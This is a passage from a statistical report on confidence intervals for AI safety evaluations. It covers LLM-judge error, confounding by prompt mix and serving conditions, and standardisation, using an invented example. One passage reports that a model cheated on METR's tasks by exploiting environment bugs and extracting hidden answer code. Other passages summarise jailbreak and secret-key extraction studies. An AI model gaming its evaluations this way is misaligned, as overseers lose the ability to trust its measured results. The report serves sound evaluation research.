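# Confidence intervals for AI safety evaluation effects when prompt mix or model version confounds the comparison and a model does the scoring

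## What a safety evaluation measures and the three ways its interval can mislead

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on explaining how to build a weapon. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts and label each response as a violation or not. The share of responses that truly break the rule is the violation rate. People usually want to know whether a new version breaks the rule less often than the old one, and by how much. If version A breaks the rule on 5% of some population of prompts, and version B on 3% of the same population, the effect of moving from A to B is a drop of 2 percentage points.

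Real effects are often about that small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them (±0.73 points), compared with 96.34% (±0.16 points) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The newer model's failure rate was therefore 5.33%, which is 1.67 points higher than the earlier model's 3.66%.

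The confidence interval for a difference between two model versions can mislead in three ways. The evaluators may have drawn too few prompts. They may have tested the versions on different prompts or under different settings. The classifier or language model that labelled the responses may have got some of them wrong. The usual formula for the interval accounts for only the first problem.

### The scorer and its mistakes

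People read every response in small tests, but human grading is slow and expensive, and the number of evaluations keeps growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives these reasons for the move to automated grading. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best automated grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans, while taking several orders of magnitude less time and money. Matching a few non-experts is an undemanding standard, but the savings make automated grading understandably attractive to evaluators. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a Claude model grades the responses to 1,350 pairs of political prompts for even-handedness.

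The scorer is whatever trained classifier or language model puts the label on each response. If it labels 45 responses out of 100 as violations, the flagged rate is 45%, whatever the violation rate may be. To find out how far apart the two are, someone has to check the scorer against people. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for language models that accept audio, includes a check of this kind on 500 responses:

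| | Scorer: safe | Scorer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

Responses that carry both a trusted human label and the scorer's label form a calibration set, and this one has 500 members. Sensitivity is the probability that the scorer flags a true violation: here 183 out of 186, or about 98%. Specificity is the probability that it passes a response that is not a violation: here 271 out of 314, or about 86%. The scorer catches nearly everything and raises a fair number of false alarms as well. Humans found violations in 37% of the sample and the scorer flagged 45%. (The researchers drew the sample separately from different groups of responses, so neither figure need match the rate in a wider population.)

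Human annotators can disagree about how to label a response. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), three trained annotators labelled 500 responses independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A majority vote of five language models matched the human majority on 92.2% of the same responses. The paper attributes most of the remaining mismatch to the ambiguity of the task. Everything that follows treats the trusted human label as the truth, a convention that is only as good as the written criterion and the people who apply it.

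### What the ordinary interval covers

Suppose a model's true violation rate is 10% and evaluators test it on 1,000 prompts. They will rarely count exactly 100 violations; one sample of prompts might give 92 and another 109. This chance difference between the observed and true rates is sampling error, and with 109 violations it is 0.9 percentage points. It arises partly from which prompts the evaluators happened to pick and partly from the model, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the sampling method, the hardware and the evaluation procedure among the causes of this variation in answers, and criticizes evaluation software for often treating models as if they gave one fixed answer to each prompt.

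The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error over many repeats of the study. For a simple share $p$ of $n$ unrelated responses it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 10% of 1,000 prompts gives 0.95 points. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for sampling error. In Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the recipe for a 95% interval is the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors. An observed rate of 10% would therefore come with an interval from about 8.1% to 11.9%. The company's argument for reporting one is that nobody cares about these particular questions. They stand in for a "question universe" from which someone might have drawn a different set, and the average over that universe is what the evaluator wants to know.

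The difference between two rates is noisier than either rate alone. If two versions both have a rate near 10%, and each answers a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.34 percentage points and the 95% interval is the estimate ±2.6 points. A test of that size would usually miss a true drop of 2 points.

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the target quantity, the number that the evaluation set out to estimate. If 100 teams each ran the study on fresh prompts and computed a 95% interval, about 95 of those intervals should contain the true value. Coverage is a property of the procedure and can't be observed in a single study. The procedure can be relied on to reach its stated coverage only when its assumptions hold.

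### Why bias is worse than noise

Bias is the difference between the average result and the target quantity, and repeating the evaluation does not remove it. Suppose a hypothetical scorer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity grades 1,000 responses from the model with a true violation rate of 10%. It flags 90 of the 100 violations and 45 of the 900 harmless responses. The flagged rate is therefore 13.5%, so the bias is 3.5 percentage points.

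Now suppose that an evaluator computes the ordinary 95% interval from the scorer's labels and forgets that they are a scorer's labels. The arithmetic for three sizes of test runs as follows:

| Prompts | Typical interval | Studies whose interval contains the true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8% to 20.2% | about 87% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% to 15.6% | about 9% |
| 10,000 | 12.8% to 14.2% | practically none |

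With 100 prompts, the interval is so wide that it usually contains the right answer despite the bias. With 10,000, it looks authoritative but almost always misses the right answer, because the extra data has narrowed it around the wrong number, 13.5%. An evaluator can recognize a noisy result by its wide interval, but can't detect the bias from the last row of the table.

This happens with real judges too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several kinds of confidence interval for the rate at which people prefer one model's answers to another's, using three pairs of models and two language-model judges. The uncorrected intervals were supposed to contain the true rate 90% of the time, but they contained it 0% of the time where the judge's bias was substantial.

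Human labels make it possible to correct for the judge's errors, but they add sampling error because the calibration set is itself a sample. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that a very large test set removes the uncertainty in the flagged rate but does not reduce the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In one of their settings, about 200 human-labelled responses were needed to make the interval shorter than 10 points, even with an unlimited supply of scored responses.

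### When the two sides are not alike

Confounding is a difference between the conditions, other than the one under study, that also affects the violation rate. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 make a handy example. The 94.67% comes from the bare model, as developers reach it through the programming interface. On the company's chat site the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words, and there its harmless response rate was 99.53%. Someone who set that figure against the 96.34% that Opus 5 scored without a system prompt would conclude that the newer model was 3.2 points better. With neither model on a system prompt, it was 1.67 points worse. No number of extra prompts would repair the first comparison, so confounding behaves like bias in the table above. (Anthropic itself keeps the two settings in separate columns.)

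Giving both versions identical prompts helps a great deal, but the source of the prompts can still bias the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Attacker models generated them with instructions to defeat past GPT models. Two of those earlier models refused less often than Astra on this set, and OpenAI warns that this is to be expected. The published 95% intervals account for chance in the results, but they don't measure how much of Astra's lead comes from using prompts aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores across its system cards, since the policies, graders and datasets change between them.

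### What "misspecified scorer" means

A scorer can be inaccurate and still do little harm. If it does better than guessing, and its sensitivity and specificity are known and are the same for every response, arithmetic can correct for its errors. Problems arise when the scorer is misspecified, which can happen in two ways.

The scorer may not measure the target quantity. In many jailbreak studies, a judge counts an attack as a success when the model complies with the prompt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that complying with some of them would not be a violation. One prompt filed under adult content asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not violate OpenAI's policy on any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts under political activities, they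 judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for only one. A judge could detect compliance perfectly on these prompts and still give a useless violation rate. Anthropic's grading of Fable 5.1 has a milder, deliberate version of this problem. The company graded conservatively to catch more kinds of failure, and many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. Whether those responses count as violations depends on the criterion, and the ±0.73 does not include uncertainty about which criterion is right.

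Alternatively, the scorer measures roughly the right thing, but its errors do not follow the pattern that the analysis assumes. It is convenient to assume that the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity for all responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because the judges it tested were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) add that a judge's bias may also depend on the type of response and the scoring method. The UK AI Security Institute, where they work, notes that some judges favour longer outputs and models from their own family.

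Differential error, where the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the two versions, is the main danger in a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of responses from each. Because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, a 14-point effect where none exists. The *SARSteer* check shows how this could happen in practice. All 43 false alarms were responses that began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as prevention advice. A new version that explains its refusals at greater length would probably be falsely flagged more often than one that refuses briefly, and so would look less safe.

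A comparison can still mislead after the judge's scores are corrected with human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applied one set of judge error rates to two models, although the judge's actual error rates differed between them. On a biology test, the corrected comparison was confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

### The running example

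One invented example will carry the calculations from here on. Versions A and B of a model have each answered 2,000 logged prompts, that is, prompts recorded while the model was in use. Some are plain requests. Others are adversarial, written to get round the model's refusals. The two logs contain very different amounts of each:

| | Plain prompts | True violation rate | Adversarial prompts | True violation rate |
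|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1,800 | 2% | 200 | 20% |
| Version B | 1,200 | 1% | 800 | 15% |

B is safer than A on both plain and adversarial prompts, but it faced four times as many adversarial prompts, so it looks worse if someone pools the results in each log. The table includes the true violation rates so that the reader can check each method against them. A real evaluator would not know these rates and would have only the two logs, a scorer that makes mistakes, and the budget for a limited number of human labels. From these, the evaluator has to estimate how much lower B's violation rate is on the same mix of prompts and how wide the interval around that estimate should be.

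This report first defines the effect exactly, then shows how to remove the difference in prompt mix and find a standard error that holds when responses are related. It next covers how scorer error changes the measured effect, how to correct that error with human labels, and what changes when the scorer errs differently on A and B. It ends with bootstrap intervals, bounds for errors that nobody can estimate, and the choice of sample sizes.

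## Stating the effect before computing an interval

In the running example, asking how much safer B is than A doesn't specify which mix of prompts to use, how many tries the model gets at each prompt, or what counts as a violation. An interval's coverage is undefined until the target quantity is stated. Two evaluators can analyse the same logs correctly and publish intervals that don't overlap because they estimated different quantities.

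Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of jailbreaks are often flawed in a way that nobody would accept in a medical trial. They liken these comparisons to claiming that a new drug is better because two-year survival with it is higher than three-year survival with the old drug.

In symbols, the effect is

$$\Delta = \theta_B - \theta_A,$$

where $\theta_A$ is the probability that version A breaks the rule on a prompt drawn at random from the population, and $\theta_B$ is the same probability for version B. "Breaks the rule", "a prompt", "the population" and "version" all need a definition before anyone looks at the data.

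### What counts as a violation

The scoring rule can matter more than the sampling error. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

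| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the interval under the standard rule is already eight times the lower end, but changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20, well outside that interval. Running more tasks would narrow each interval but would not bring the estimates together, because one rule measures how long a task the model can complete honestly and another measures how long a task it can get marked as complete by any means. Discarding the attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR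 does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Violation rates have the same weakness as time horizons, which measure capability. An evaluator must decide in advance how to treat a partial answer, a refusal that includes useful detail, or an error message. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scores a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. A model that averages 0.5 may have complied fully with half the prompts and refused the rest, or been evasive on all of them. If only full compliance counts as a violation, the violation rate is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

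### Which prompts

In the running example, the size of the effect depends on how many prompts of each kind the population contains:

| Population of prompts | Version A | Version B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 2% | 1% | −1 point |
| Three plain to one adversarial | 6.5% | 4.5% | −2 points |
| Adversarial only | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

All three effects are correct. An evaluator who cares about ordinary users might want something near the first, while one who expects determined attackers might want the last.

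With real models, even the direction of the effect can change with the prompt set. Naphade tested 14 models on an older set of prompts and on a new set generated by a language model, using the same judge for both. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 for safety on the older set and Qwen3-235B scored 0.73, but on the English prompts in the new set they scored 0.62 and 0.67. The new set has about 670 English prompts, so chance may explain part of the second gap. No one can therefore check the claim that Kimi K2 is safer than Qwen3-235B without knowing which population of prompts it refers to.

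Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related problem. If a model breaks the rule on 40% of adult-content prompts and 20% of hate-speech prompts, the adult-content prompts may have been harder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the comparison makes sense when both sets reflect what users really ask. It then shows which kind of violation is more common in use, but not that the model is inherently weaker in one area.

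### Responses, prompts, goals and repeated attempts

Suppose an evaluator has 100 harmful goals, makes ten attempts at each, and finds 50 violations among the 1,000 responses. The violation rate per response is 5%. The share of goals with at least one violation could be anywhere from 5%, if the same five goals produced all 50, to 50%, if each violation came from a different goal. "Attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that it normally means a share of goals. Papers often don't make clear how many attempts each goal received.

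The number of attempts per prompt can make a very large difference to the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established rival. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each prompt with their own method, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, but they generated only one response per prompt with the rival method. The 0.89 is essentially the probability of at least one success in 392 tries, while the 0.31 is the probability of success in one try.

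If each try is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The term $(1-p)^K$ is the probability that every try fails. With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, in 50 tries and $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, in 392 tries. A model that almost always refuses can therefore look almost defenceless. The rival method may still be worse, but comparing 0.89 with 0.31 can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well.

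Putting the average single-try rate into the formula generally gives the wrong answer because the rate differs between prompts. Suppose two models each break the rule on 10% of single attempts. The first has a 10% chance of breaking it on every prompt, while the second always breaks it on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. After ten attempts per prompt, the first model has broken the rule at least once on 65% of prompts, and the second still on 10%.

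Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated part of the experiment. The single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 across most sampling settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made responses more varied, because more prompts went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

An evaluator who wants a best-of-many rate therefore needs to know how the violation probability varies across prompts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates that variation by fitting a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With 5 trials per task, the estimates tracked a reference based on 80 trials. That would greatly reduce the sampling needed, though the result depends on the fitted curve, and a few trials give little information about prompts that fail once in a thousand attempts.

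Neither target is better in general. A single attempt reasonably describes an ordinary user's experience, while someone with a script can try hundreds of times. Either way, both versions must get the same number of attempts.

### These prompts or the wider population

Sometimes the effect of interest concerns only a fixed set of prompts. For example, a company that has collected 200 prompts on which its model failed may want to know whether a new version still fails on them. More often the prompts represent a wider population, as in Anthropic's "question universe", and the interval must then also account for the uncertainty from sampling them.

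Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A answers 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, so B is better by exactly two on those 100 questions, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger population, each model's score has a standard deviation of about five questions, so a gap of two is unremarkable.

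Wang separates the total variance into two parts. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model breaks the rule on prompt $i$. The between-prompt variance $V_b$ describes how much the $p_i$ differ from each other. The within-prompt variance $V_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and describes how much the answers to one prompt change from run to run. With $n$ independently drawn prompts and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

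$$\frac{V_w}{nR} \;\text{ for these prompts,}\qquad \frac{V_b}{n}+\frac{V_w}{nR}\;\text{ for the wider population.}$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With 1,000 prompts and one run of each, the erratic and consistent models both have a standard error of 0.95 percentage points for a claim about the wider population of prompts. Running each prompt ten times cuts the erratic model's standard error to 0.30 points but doesn't change the consistent model's, because its uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of prompts. For a claim about these 1,000 prompts only, the consistent model's standard error is zero.

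Real models fall between the two. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked one of OpenAI's models each of 401 benchmark questions three times under each of four conditions. The three answers disagreed on 6% to 21% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and the condition.

The sources of randomness that belong in each interval are as follows:

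| Source of randomness | These prompts | Wider population |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers differently on another run | Include | Include |
| Another draw would have produced other prompts | Leave out | Include |
| Another calibration set would have given other estimates of the scorer's errors | Include | Include |

The last row applies whenever human labels correct the scorer's results. An evaluator who reruns the same prompts twenty times and reports the spread of the scores has measured only the noise in the first row. Wang notes that some published evaluations use this spread as their only measure of noise.

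Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They estimate the second with mixed models, which give each question its own difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its summary of this work, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary standard error makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide because it includes variation between questions, which adds no uncertainty when the set of questions is fixed.

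No formula can establish that the prompts are a random sample from the population people care about. A language model wrote the new prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live*, so the wider population is, strictly speaking, all the prompts that model would write, and real users may ask for quite different things.

### The model or the whole deployed version

"Version B" could mean the model weights alone, or the weights together with the system prompt, content filters and sampling settings that users encounter. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested an Alibaba image editor both ways. When they ran the open model on their own machines, it blocked none of their requests. Alibaba's online service, which is based on that model, blocked 11.8% of the requests that came with an unsafe image. If the weights are the same in both, the company's extra layers account for the whole difference.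 All of those blocks were persistent error messages, which Yang and colleagues chose to count as blocks. If they had excluded the errors as technical failures, they would have found no difference.

Filters can also prevent an evaluation from testing the model at all. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores because the companies' API moderation blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The difference between the two deployed systems on those prompts is zero, but the scores can't be used to estimate the difference between the models without moderation.

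Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and the chat site on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The model answered 88.5% of questions correctly through the API and 85.9% through the chat site. With web search turned on, it scored lower through the API (80.6%) than through the chat site (84.4%). Any comparison of the two routes therefore has to specify the search setting.

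To estimate the effect of the weights, an evaluator should run both versions with the same system prompt, filters and sampling settings, because a filter on only one version would confound the comparison. To estimate the effect of replacing one deployed version with another, the evaluator should keep each version's own filter, because the filter is part of what users get.

### Difference or ratio

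In the running example, B halves the violation rate on plain prompts and cuts it by a quarter on adversarial ones. The improvement is larger on plain prompts as a ratio, but five times larger on adversarial prompts as a difference (5 percentage points against 1). The difference is usually more useful for a decision because it gives the change in the number of harmful responses. A drop of 2 points, for example, means 20,000 fewer violations per million prompts. A ratio can also make a trivial change look dramatic, since going from 2 violations to 1 in 100,000 responses is a 50% reduction.

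Odds ratios can also make a small gap in accuracy look large. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. For the 2.6-point gap on SafetyBench without search, Encarnación and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.92, and conclude that the chat site was roughly half as likely to be correct. That is a misreading, because the chat site was about 97% as likely to be correct (85.9% against 88.5%). The odds ratio computed from those two overall percentages is 0.79. The 0.53 comes from a mixed model that compares the odds on the same question, which generally gives odds ratios further from 1 than overall percentages do.

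### The target in the running example

The target is the change in violation rate, in percentage points, from replacing deployed version A with deployed version B. Each version gets one attempt at each prompt, and the trusted human label decides whether the response is a violation. The prompts represent a wider population with three plain prompts for every adversarial one, the mix in the two logs combined (3,000 plain and 1,000 adversarial). An evaluator who expected more attacks after the release could defend a different mix, but should choose it before seeing the results. With the true rates from the table, the target is 4.5% minus 6.5%, or −2 percentage points.

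## Removing confounding by prompt mix and model version

The surest way to estimate the −2-point effect is to give both versions the same prompts. An evaluator could draw 1,500 plain and 500 adversarial prompts from the target population and run all 2,000 through A and B. Neither version could then look worse because it had faced harder prompts. With the true rates of the running example, the 95% interval would be about ±1.3 points. Comparing the two answers to each prompt could narrow it further. The 4,000 responses in the existing logs give a wider interval, which depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

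An evaluator who has logs can often remove this confounding by replaying the logged prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that generating new text is cheap but getting trusted labels for it is expensive. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a harder case, in which users choose a model and also judge its output. A reader who likes short answers may choose a terse model and rate it highly, which inflates its raw ratings. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replaying stored prompts, combined with a small experiment that assigns models at random, is enough to recover each model's value. The logs add precision, but the comparison is valid without them. In a safety evaluation, the annotators apply a written criterion, and if they don't know which version wrote a response, replay alone should remove most of the problem.

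The proof covers only single responses. In a long conversation, the user's later prompts depend on the model's earlier replies, so replaying the tenth turn of a conversation with A makes B continue an exchange it might never have had.

### What else changes with the version

Using identical prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the model version if something else changes along with it, most commonly the date. Suppose an evaluator tested A in June and tests B in August. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two things that a provider may have done in between without changing the model's name. "Version drift" means that the model stays the same but its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings change, and "product drift" means that the provider replaces or removes the model itself. The evaluator can't tell from the responses whether either has happened.

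Both kinds of change can affect a safety result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Results can also change when the exact model is fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares June and August results from one pinned model, which had begun to refuse two veterinary questions by August. One of its bias measures halved while a closely related one did not change, so an evaluator who tracked a single overall score could have missed the difference.

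Running both versions over the same days, in random order, fixes this because a change in the service then affects both about equally. This is possible only while the old version is still available. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for auditing AI providers, including whether old and new versions overlap during a transition. If A is already gone, all its stored responses come from before the switch and all of B's come from after it, so reweighting cannot separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date.

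The hardware and software that run a model can also affect its violation rate. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. They varied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Without quantisation, the attacks succeeded against CodeLlama 7B 18% of the time in one published packaging and 19% in another. With 4-bit weights, the rates were 15% and 58%. The label "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" is therefore too vague to assign a violation rate to. So is "GPT-3.5 Turbo", since one dated snapshot revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. Of the 72 research papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 53 described the model too vaguely to identify it exactly.

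Which of these things to hold fixed depends on the target:

| Changes with the version | To compare model weights | To compare deployed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Run both over the same days | Run both over the same days |
| Hosting provider | Same for both | Each version's own |
| Quantisation | Same for both | Whatever users get |
| Sampling settings | Same for both | Each version's own |
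| System prompt and filters | Same for both | Each version's own |
| Scorer | One frozen scorer | One frozen scorer |

The scorer has to stay the same in either case. Evertz and colleagues also rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose paper had specified the model only as "GPT-4". With one GPT-4 snapshot it caught 82% of the hateful posts, and with another 41%. An evaluator who scored A with the first and B with the second would miss far more of B's violations and might well report an improvement. The cure is cheap if someone has kept the old responses: pick one scorer, record its exact version and prompt, and rescore everything from both sides with it. (A frozen scorer can still be harsher on one version than on the other, which takes human labels to find out.)

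### Matched prompts with unmatched serving

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested whether larger models are harder to jailbreak. The study gave 12 models the same 400 harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the wrapped requests succeeded 70.8% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 51.2% against the 7-billion-parameter model and 12.6% against the 72-billion-parameter model.

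The models received the same prompts but were served differently. The two smaller models ran in 4-bit form on a free GPU in Google Colab, with their default sampling settings. The largest ran through OpenRouter, which routes each request to one of several hosting companies, with whatever settings that company used. Pal accepts that the design "cannot separate size from serving" and that it lacks the decisive control, which is to run one model both ways.

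The change in serving can't explain all of the size effect. The models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters both ran locally, and the 20-point gap between them is far larger than its sampling error of about ±7 points. Meta's Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which also ran locally, differ by 12 points in the same direction. The 39-point fall from 7 to 72 billion parameters is harder to attribute to size because the serving changed as well. In one packaging of CodeLlama, 4-bit weights alone made a 39-point difference, though that was a different model under different attacks. But hosting did not make every model safe in Pal's study. Mixtral-8x7B went through the same gateway, and attacks on it still succeeded 41% of the time. Size probably explains much of the fall, but we can't calculate an interval for its share from this study.

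Running one unchanged model under both sets of conditions would have helped, and this check works for comparisons between model versions as well as sizes. If the model's violation rate moves by 10 points, the conditions alone can produce an effect of that size.

### Matched prompts of only one kind

Identical prompts can also mislead, as a 2023 dispute over GPT-4 shows. Researchers asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The default answer had changed, which looked like a large loss of ability because the original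 test contained only primes.

The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is still a large drop but a third of the original one. The critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, had concluded that the model versions were equally bad. The choice of composites may explain why the two sides still differ. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, more than half of which are even and therefore easy.

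Both versions were tested on the same numbers and the change in behaviour was real, so this wasn't strictly confounding between the versions. But the effect depended almost entirely on the mix of primes and composites. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, the revised figures imply that it got about 70% of the composites right, against 99.8% for the June version. On the natural mix of numbers, the June version would then be about 89% accurate and the March version about 73%, because the June version called nearly every number composite.

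### When only the logs are left

Sometimes the evaluator can't rerun the old version, because the provider has withdrawn it or the tasks relied on websites that have since changed. The evaluator then has to work with whatever prompts each version happened to receive. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how such comparisons can mislead when a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models, chooses which model gets each prompt. If the router sends the harder requests to the larger model, the logs can make the larger model look worse.

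The running example has the same problem. Assume for now that the scorer is perfect and that the violations in each log match the true rates exactly. Version A has 36 violations on 1,800 plain prompts and 40 on 200 adversarial ones. B has 12 on 1,200 and 120 on 800. The crude rates are

$$\frac{36+40}{2000}=3.8\%,\qquad \frac{12+120}{2000}=6.6\%,$$

so B looks worse by 2.8 points. The ordinary standard error of this difference is

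$$\sqrt{\frac{0.038\times0.962}{2000}+\frac{0.066\times0.934}{2000}}=0.70\text{ points},$$

which gives a 95% interval from +1.4 to +4.2. It excludes zero, and it also excludes the true effect of −2 points. An evaluator who trusted it would conclude with some confidence that the safer version was the more dangerous one.

If B had received A's mix of nine plain prompts to one adversarial, its violation rate would have been 2.4%, or 1.4 points below A's. B's own mix adds 4.2 points, which puts its crude rate 2.8 points above A's. This crude difference is due more to who was using the model than to the model itself. Statisticians call this kind of reversal, where B's rate is higher overall but lower on the same mix, Simpson's paradox.

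Three assumptions allow an evaluator to undo it:

- Within each prompt category, nothing that affects the violation rate also affects which version received the prompt. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. It fails if, say, B's adversarial prompts came from more skilled attackers.
- Both versions received prompts of every category in the target population. This is overlap.
- Conditions were stable. "Version A" was one system throughout its log, and "adversarial" means the same thing in both logs. If the provider added a filter halfway through, A's 2% is an average over two systems.

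An evaluator can use the logs to check whether the categories overlap, and dated records to help assess stability, but no amount of logged data can confirm the first assumption. Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt and its logged context are enough to remove confounding from a router's logs. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer prompts in each. An evaluator who can't defend the assumption has to bound the possible bias instead. Using a classifier to assign the categories also introduces classification errors.

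The categories should describe the prompt as it stood before the model answered. Evaluators should not adjust for the length of the response or whether it contains a warning, because the model version affects both, and adjusting for them could remove part of the effect being measured. Repeated requests need similar care, because when a user rewrites a prompt after a refusal, the new prompt also depends on the version.

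### Standardisation

Standardisation computes each version's violation rate within every category and then averages those rates over one common mix. Let $q_x$ be the share of category $x$ in the target population, and let $\hat p_{Ax}$ and $\hat p_{Bx}$ be the observed violation rates. Then

$$\hat\theta_A=\sum_x q_x\,\hat p_{Ax},\qquad \hat\theta_B=\sum_x q_x\,\hat p_{Bx},\qquad \hat\Delta=\hat\theta_B-\hat\theta_A.$$

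If the responses are unrelated and the mix is fixed in advance, the variance of the effect is

$$\sum_x q_x^2\left[\frac{\hat p_{Ax}(1-\hat p_{Ax})}{n_{Ax}}+\frac{\hat p_{Bx}(1-\hat p_{Bx})}{n_{Bx}}\right],$$

where $n_{Ax}$ and $n_{Bx}$ are the numbers of prompts in the category. With the target of 75% plain and 25% adversarial prompts, the arithmetic is:

| | Violations | Rate | Share in target | Adds to rate (points) | Adds to variance (squared points) |
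|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 36 of 1,800 | 2% | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.061 |
| A, adversarial | 40 of 200 | 20% | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.500 |
| B, plain | 12 of 1,200 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.046 |
| B, adversarial | 120 of 800 | 15% | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.100 |

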